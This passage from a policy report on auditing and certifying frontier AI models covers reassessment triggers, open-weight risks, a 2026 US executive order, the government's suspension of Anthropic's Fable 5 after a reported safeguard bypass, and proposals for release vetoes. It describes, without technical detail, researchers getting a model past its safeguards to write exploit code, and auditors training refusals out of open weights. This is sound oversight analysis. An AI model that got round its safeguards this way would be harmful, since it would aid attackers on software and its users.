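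A six-month term for the certificate is a compromise. The three-year term of an ISO management certificate would be far too long for a frontier model. Anthropic once required a comprehensive assessment every three months but found that its teams were spending their time on frequent tests instead of better ones. It then required an assessment after six months of improvements to a model following its initial training, or after a fourfold increase in effective compute, whichever came first. Model A's certificate could use similar limits and end earlier if something important changes.

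### What should end the certificate early

The Chinese standard requires another in-house assessment after "important" updates. OpenAI reassesses a model after a significant change in how people can use it, such as letting customers train it further or adding major features. Both rules are reasonable, but the developer largely decides what counts as important or significant. A certificate should define in advance which changes require reassessment.

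| Event | Example | Effect on the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| New tools | Model A gets a web browser | It doesn't cover the new version until the auditor has repeated the agent tests |
| Further training | The developer swaps in a later snapshot | It doesn't cover the snapshot until a short retest, followed by a full audit if the results differ too much |
| Weaker safeguards | The developer loosens a filter to reduce complaints | The auditor suspends it until the filter has passed the same attacks as before |
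| New elicitation method | Researchers publish a technique that doubles the model's hacking score | The auditor repeats the capability tests within 30 days |
| Incident | The model attacks an outsider, or someone steals its weights | The auditor suspends it at once, and revokes it if the main finding was wrong |

A new elicitation method is easy to overlook because the developer hasn't changed the model, but the method can show that the auditor underestimated what the model can do. OpenAI already promises in its framework to reassess its evaluations as techniques improve.

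A retest should always compare the new version with the version on the certificate. Suppose the rules allow an update without a full audit if it raises the hacking score by less than 5 points. If the developer compares each version with the one before it, ten updates of 4 points each could add 40 points without an audit. Comparing with the certified version would require an audit at the second update, when the total increase reaches 8 points.

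The rules shouldn't discourage urgent repairs. If the developer discovers a way around its filters on a Saturday, it should fix them that day and let the auditor check the change on Monday. It should keep the certificate as long as the change only makes the safeguards stricter.

Customers also need to know when a certificate has ended. A PDF on the developer's website could stay there for years after its findings stopped being true, so the auditor should keep a public register with the current status of every certificate and the reason for any suspension.

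### When people read a certificate as a guarantee

Most customers will read only the word "certified" on Model A's certificate, and many will take it to mean "safe". The developer's sales staff may encourage that reading. A company that builds a medical chatbot on Model A might also advertise a "certified AI", even though nobody tested the model's medical advice.

Even a careful audit can be wrong. If a certificate contains 20 independent findings, each with a 5% chance of being false, there is a 64% chance that at least one is false, which readers are unlikely to work out themselves.

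Few people read long warnings, so the certificate could begin with one plain sentence, such as "This certificate covers cyberattacks and biological weapons, for one version of Model A, until 31 July 2027." Anyone who advertises the certificate should have to include that sentence, and the auditor should be able to suspend the certificate if the developer leaves it out.

A certificate may be most dangerous when the developer's own staff misread it. A manager who thinks the auditor has dealt with the risks may move people from monitoring to the next product. The certificate's conditions make this harder, but only if the auditor checks after launch that the developer is meeting them.

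### Hosted and open-weight models

Everything so far assumes that Model A runs on its developer's servers. If a new attack appears, the developer can change the filters for everyone, ban an account or switch the model off. The developer can therefore still act on a certificate's expiry, even if the expiry doesn't oblige it to.

If the developer publishes the weights instead, it loses that control.

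| | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor can certify | A service, with its filters, monitoring and limits on access | A file |
| Can customers check the version? | Only indirectly | Yes, by comparing hashes |
| Who can alter the model? | Mainly the developer | Anyone with a copy and suitable computers |
| What happens after a serious discovery? | The developer can fix or withdraw the model | The developer can publish a new version, but old copies remain |
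| What expiry achieves | The auditor must test again before renewing | It warns careful users and has no effect on others |

Open weights have advantages for an audit. Independent researchers can repeat the auditor's tests, look inside the model and find problems that the auditor missed. The developer also can't secretly replace a version that people have already downloaded. For a model with modest abilities, these benefits may easily outweigh the loss of control.

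The Chinese standard is meant to keep some control over models that run on a user's own device. The user must activate the service through an official channel, and the provider must push security updates and new keyword lists whenever the device is online. These rules can work for an ordinary phone owner who leaves the software alone, but not against someone who has copied the weights and runs them with other software.

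The auditor of an open-weight model should therefore ignore any safeguard that a user can remove. OpenAI's framework already recommends further training as part of the capability tests if a developer plans to release the weights. An auditor could spend several weeks training the refusals out of Model A and improving its hacking skills, then test the result. If the altered model is too dangerous to release, so is the original, even if the original reliably refuses harmful requests.

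The safety margin should also be larger for published weights. A hosted model's certificate only has to hold for six months, but criminals could still be using downloaded weights years later, with better tools and cheaper computers. The developer could offer the model as a hosted service first and publish the weights only after months of use and a second audit. By then the developer would know more about what people can do with Model A, and could still decide not to publish.

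## Who can stop a release

An auditor can refuse to certify a model, but the developer can release it anyway unless someone with legal authority stops it. In China, the internet regulator can block a release by rejecting the developer's filing. The European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model, though usually only after launch. Congress hasn't passed a law that lets the US government block a model for failing a safety test, but the government still made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026.

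### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. According to O'Brien, writing for the Associated Press, he had postponed a signing less than two weeks earlier because he worried that a similar policy could dull America's technological edge. The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up a process for models that are very good at hacking:

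1. Security agencies build a classified benchmark of hacking ability and set a threshold.
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is building is above the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials.
3. If the model is above it, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release "to other trusted partners".
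4. The developer and the government together choose the partners that get early access, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

O'Brien, like many others, described the third step as a review before public release, which could mean that the government's 30 days start later. Suppose Model A's developer plans to give the model to a group of banks and utilities on 4 January 2027 and to everyone on 1 February. Under the text of the order, the 30 days could begin on 5 December 2026, only days after the company's own staff start using the model. If the 30 days are counted back from the public launch, they would begin on 2 January.

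Taking part is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But this disclaimer covers only that section, so it doesn't limit the government's other powers, including export controls. Another clause says the order creates no legally enforceable rights, so a developer couldn't sue the government for failing to follow it.

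The Federation of American Scientists points out that the order contains no public definition of a "covered frontier model", so developers can't easily tell for themselves whether it covers them.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to trusted partners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, AISI and private testers had helped attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch, and that none had found a universal way past them.

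At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get an export licence before any foreign national, even an Anthropic employee in the United States, could access either model. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone.

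The two sides disagree about what led to the order. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays the government's account from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. A trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had shown a way around Fable's safeguards that Sacks said enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only when the company refused.

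Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that Amazon's researchers got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. But when Anthropic gave other models the same task, several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same code, even its small Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the shutdown kept very little from attackers. Anthropic made this comparison itself, although it says CAISI also tested the safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. The public evidence doesn't settle whether Anthropic had refused to fix the problem.

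The government lifted the export controls in stages. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let certain partners use Mythos 5 again, citing "significant progress" in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls altogether, after what he called an evaluation of the "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

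By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. It had also promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to work alongside its evaluators, and computing power for its tests. Some of these promises continued existing work, but Anthropic wasn't in a strong position to refuse them while it was trying to get its best products back.

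### Was the order legal?

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other is a rule that lets Commerce require a licence if an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm says a worldwide licence requirement on those grounds is unprecedented, because it covered people such as Canadian programmers as well as Chinese spies.

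The main legal question is whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. The Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a user receives answers but never sees the model's weights or code. The government could reply that a rival can distil a model by asking it enough questions. The essay finds this unconvincing because export rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States exclude compiled software, even though experts can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it.

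Rozenshtein thinks the government had at least a plausible case. The rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, such as equipment for cyberattacks, and some of a model's answers might qualify. That would better justify controlling those answers than cutting off all foreigners, including those who use the model for harmless tasks such as spreadsheets.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, a week before Lutnick withdrew the controls. In January, the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted whether existing law covered it.

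### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI had planned a general launch of GPT-5.6 for 26 June. Instead, at the government's request, it gave the model to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling this "bad news". The government agreed to a broad launch by 8 July. Nothing in the public record suggests that the government issued OpenAI a formal order.

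The administration finished the framework by the order's deadline at the start of August. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), citing Politico, reports that the companies wanted to keep running A/B tests, which compare two versions of a model, without government interference, and that the White House agreed. Companies outside the process couldn't read the finished framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) adds that it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner.

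The non-profit Protect Democracy requested the framework in August and sued for it on 1 September. In the group's account of the case, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) objects that officials were choosing which companies could release products, and to whom, without congressional oversight. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration then declined to hand over the key documents.

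On 30 October the government sent only a list of what it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) goes through it:

| Records | Pages | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | The framework, dated 31 July |
| 1 | 7 | A draft executive order from May, which the government cites for its legal authority |
| 28 | 46 | Messages to AI companies from 25 June to 17 September, naming partners cleared for early access |

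The government's reasons for withholding these records include national security, confidential business information and legal privilege. Its argument for hiding the messages is fair, since it says the names come from companies' customer lists. Its case for hiding all seven pages of the framework looks weaker. The executive order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, so officials could probably publish the procedure and black out anything that reveals the threshold. They say no part of the framework can be released separately.

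The 28 messages are the best public evidence that the process is used regularly. They don't show which models it covered or whether the government ever refused a general launch.

The administration also reportedly asked developers not to share new models with AISI before release, a request it dropped in October. Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still don't know whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

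### Is this licensing in practice?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the government's steps together created a licensing system, though it accepts that no single step did. The government sets the standard, influences who gets a model early, and has shown that it can make a company withdraw one. The R Street Institute, which favours free markets, similarly calls the June order the "mandatory preclearance regime" that the executive order had disclaimed.

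The government says that the framework is voluntary and that the export order dealt with one dangerous flaw at one uncooperative company. The text of the executive order supports the first claim, and the quick withdrawal of the export controls fits the second.

Between 12 and 30 June, Anthropic needed a licence to offer either model to foreigners. OpenAI didn't need one for GPT-5.6, but its main competitor had lost its best models overnight two weeks earlier, so OpenAI had an obvious reason to do as the government asked. This is probably best described as voluntary review backed by a threat. In one respect it is worse for a developer than a real licensing system, in which the developer could read the criteria and appeal against a refusal.

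The critics' label can also be misleading, because the framework reportedly covers only closed models and the benchmark behind it measures only hacking. If Model A were highly capable in biology but mediocre at hacking, the order would not prompt a review.

### Who would test, and who could block?

By the summer of 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all called for a more formal system. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares their proposals. The table also draws on Anthropic's framework and OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

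| Proposal | Who tests | Who can block | If the tester is late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | US agencies, if the developer agrees | Nobody, under the order itself | No rule, but access lasts at most 30 days |
| Anthropic's framework | The developer and an independent evaluator | An agency or a court, depending on the option | A missing evaluation can count as a violation |
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI | Nobody | The developer may release without penalty |
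| Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | An industry-funded body under federal oversight | Nobody at first, though its reviews could become a condition of selling a model | Not given in Axios' summary |
| Sam Altman (OpenAI) | A US-led international forum that certifies countries and companies | The forum, by withholding access to models and markets | Not given in Axios' summary |

According to Axios, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes an agency that could block releases "from Day 1". Anthropic's published framework is less definite. It calls for some way to "block or deter" dangerous releases, offers several options, and suggests that lawmakers could start with a lighter one.

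Under the main option, an agency could act if a developer hadn't completed the required reports or evaluations, if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access, or if either the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could then fine the developer, ban it from releasing further models until it fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Lawmakers could limit this power by making the agency go to court for each remedy, or by barring it from acting on its own view of the risk.

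The evaluator would review the developer's risk reports regularly, so a company could launch a model between two reviews. This differs somewhat from the approval before every flight that a comparison with aviation suggests.

Under these limits, the agency couldn't have acted on its own view of the risk, so Amazon's report alone wouldn't have been enough to shut Fable down in June. That would have spared Anthropic's customers the shutdown, but it would also leave the agency waiting for an evaluator if somebody found a dangerous bypass. Anthropic suggests temporary emergency measures that would lapse unless a court upheld them. For those to work, the law should let a confirmed bypass trigger a new evaluation within days.

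OpenAI proposes making a CAISI evaluation compulsory for the most capable models once CAISI has the staff for it. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response. Federal agencies would also stop using frontier systems that hadn't gone through a recognised evaluation, which would give developers a commercial reason to take part.

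*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a critique with the same main title as the blueprint, focuses on the deadline. If CAISI runs out of time, the developer may release the model, so the check is weakest when CAISI is busiest. Publicity and lawsuits may deter ordinary carelessness, but they can't undo a catastrophe. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission to release.

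Suppose CAISI has 30 days to test Model A and discovers on day 25 that a new tool makes the model much better at hacking. Under OpenAI's plan, the developer could launch on day 31 while CAISI was still measuring the improvement. A single two-week extension, with a published reason, would be a small burden on the developer and would remove most of the temptation to stall until the testing period ends.

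Hassabis bases his proposal on FINRA, the private body that supervises American stockbrokers under federal oversight. A similar body for AI could probably start sooner than a new agency and pay its staff better, but the companies it judged would fund it. Altman bases his on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites around the world. An international forum is the only one of these ideas that directly addresses foreign developers, and it would probably be the slowest to set up. Altman's proposal also goes further than his own company's blueprint, in which nobody can block a release.

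### Limits agreed by the companies

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a check that could apply long before a model's release. According to The Next Web, they want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring that gap with perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text.

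Developers can calculate perplexity during training with little compute. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. He added that using it would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at a task such as hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Kaplan still published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI.

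Perplexity might work as an early warning that companies should start testing. A perplexity limit has the same weakness as a compute threshold, and an agreement between companies doesn't bind a competitor that hasn't signed.

### Bills in Congress

Several bills and drafts from 2026 would change who can stop a release or who does the testing.

| Bill | Effect | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| Senate draft on AI | Would override state laws and let the federal government block a release | Negotiators were drafting it in September |
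| Frontier Act and AI Kill Switch Act | Early attempts to set rules for frontier models and for restricting them, according to the Center for American Progress | Introduced by August |
| Great American AI Act | Would have licensed auditors check developers, who could ignore their advice | Discussion draft, published in June |
| Remote Access Security Act | Would extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology | Passed the House in January |
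| CAISI bill | Would write CAISI into law | Passed a House committee in June |

Any bill that hasn't become law when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Model A's developer should therefore plan its February launch around the executive order and the state laws.

### Would a veto favour large companies?

Large developers already have the lawyers and security staff to get through a complicated approval process. Axios reports that critics fear "regulatory capture", in which rules meant for safety end up protecting the companies that helped write them. Khan compares the audits and tests in OpenAI's blueprint to a tollbooth that a startup reaches just as it begins to compete at the frontier.

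Anthropic proposes covering only developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on research. This would exempt nearly every startup, but also any small company that built a very dangerous model. Anthropic acknowledges part of this problem and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later. A capability threshold would burden small companies much less if the government paid for the tests.

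Khan notes that OpenAI's rules for reporting incidents assume a developer can see how people use its model, which it can't do once the weights are public. Exempting open models, as the White House framework reportedly does, avoids demands that developers can't meet but is hard to defend on safety grounds. The June order took effect within hours because Anthropic ran the models on servers it controlled. If it had published the weights, an order would have come too late, so the case for a check before release is strongest for open models.

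A veto over American models also wouldn't bind a developer in China. China's Kimi K2.7 was one of the models that found the same flaws as Fable in Anthropic's tests. A veto can therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability, which gives people time to fix their software, but it probably can't stop the spread.

### Could officials abuse the power?

Anthropic's history with the administration illustrates this worry. In February, according to the R Street Institute, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop contract terms against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June export order. The government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking skills.

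That doesn't prove the order was revenge. The Center for American Progress, a harsh critic, concedes that it may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. But because the criteria are secret, nobody outside the government can tell whether it was legitimate. The think tank imagines officials giving one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and denying it to the other.

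Supporters of a veto reply that a law could include protections the current arrangement lacks. Anthropic's framework would require equal treatment of equally capable models and a fast court appeal, and the Center for American Progress would add compulsory disclosure and possibly a congressional override. The reply is a good one because the government has already used the power without any of these protections. The protections would make abuse riskier for officials but wouldn't rule it out, especially if judges deferred to secret evidence.

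### Is a model a form of speech?

The customer who sued over the June order argued that Fable and its answers are "informational materials". US sanctions law protects such materials, partly to keep the government from controlling what people may read. The Harvard Law Review essay finds the argument plausible but notes that the export-control law Commerce used doesn't include this protection. That law's regulations have their own exception for widely available software.

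American courts are especially suspicious of rules that stop publication in advance, so the wording of a veto would matter. A rule against releasing a model that can hack into hospital computers is easier to defend than one that lets officials judge the views it expresses. Under China's filing system, officials mostly judge what models say, and the Center for American Progress fears that American officials could secretly demand changes to a model's answers as a condition of release. A law could reduce that risk by letting the agency consider only the dangerous capabilities listed in the law.

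### How long would approval take?

Delay harms safety as well as business, because the defenders who repair software need good models too. During the 18 days that Fable and Mythos were offline, defenders could not use them, and neither could anyone else.

A 30-day review looks manageable if the agency has enough staff. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers. If each released six covered models a year, the agency would have 900 days of reviews a year, or an average of two to three running at once. Launches tend to cluster, so it would need capacity for perhaps five or six. METR's usual tests of one model take one to two weeks, but a thorough audit takes months, so a 30-day review could catch only obvious problems.

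### Are the tests good enough to justify a veto?

Khan points out that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or AI that speeds up its own development, two of the main risks in OpenAI's blueprint. Definitions also take time to settle. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later officials still hadn't decided which incidents companies must report.

The June dispute also arose because there was no accepted scale for how serious a bypass is. Anthropic has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It scores how much a bypass adds to what attackers could already do, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easy it is to use, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on at least the first two. But Anthropic helped write the scale after losing its models for 18 days, so an independent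 body should test it before any regulator relies on it.

Immature tests are a reason for caution about both blocking and releasing a model. A regulator might block a harmless model, but a developer relying on the same tests might release a dangerous one. The second mistake could be much worse, and it is permanent if the developer has published the weights.

An agency's veto could start with the risks that evaluators measure best. If a model takes over a simulated network in testing, a second team can confirm it from the logs, so the agency could block the release for a few weeks, or longer if a court extends the block. Evaluators measure automated AI research less precisely, and METR's estimates for a single model ranged from 11 hours to more than 270. For that risk, the agency could publish its objections and leave the decision to the developer.
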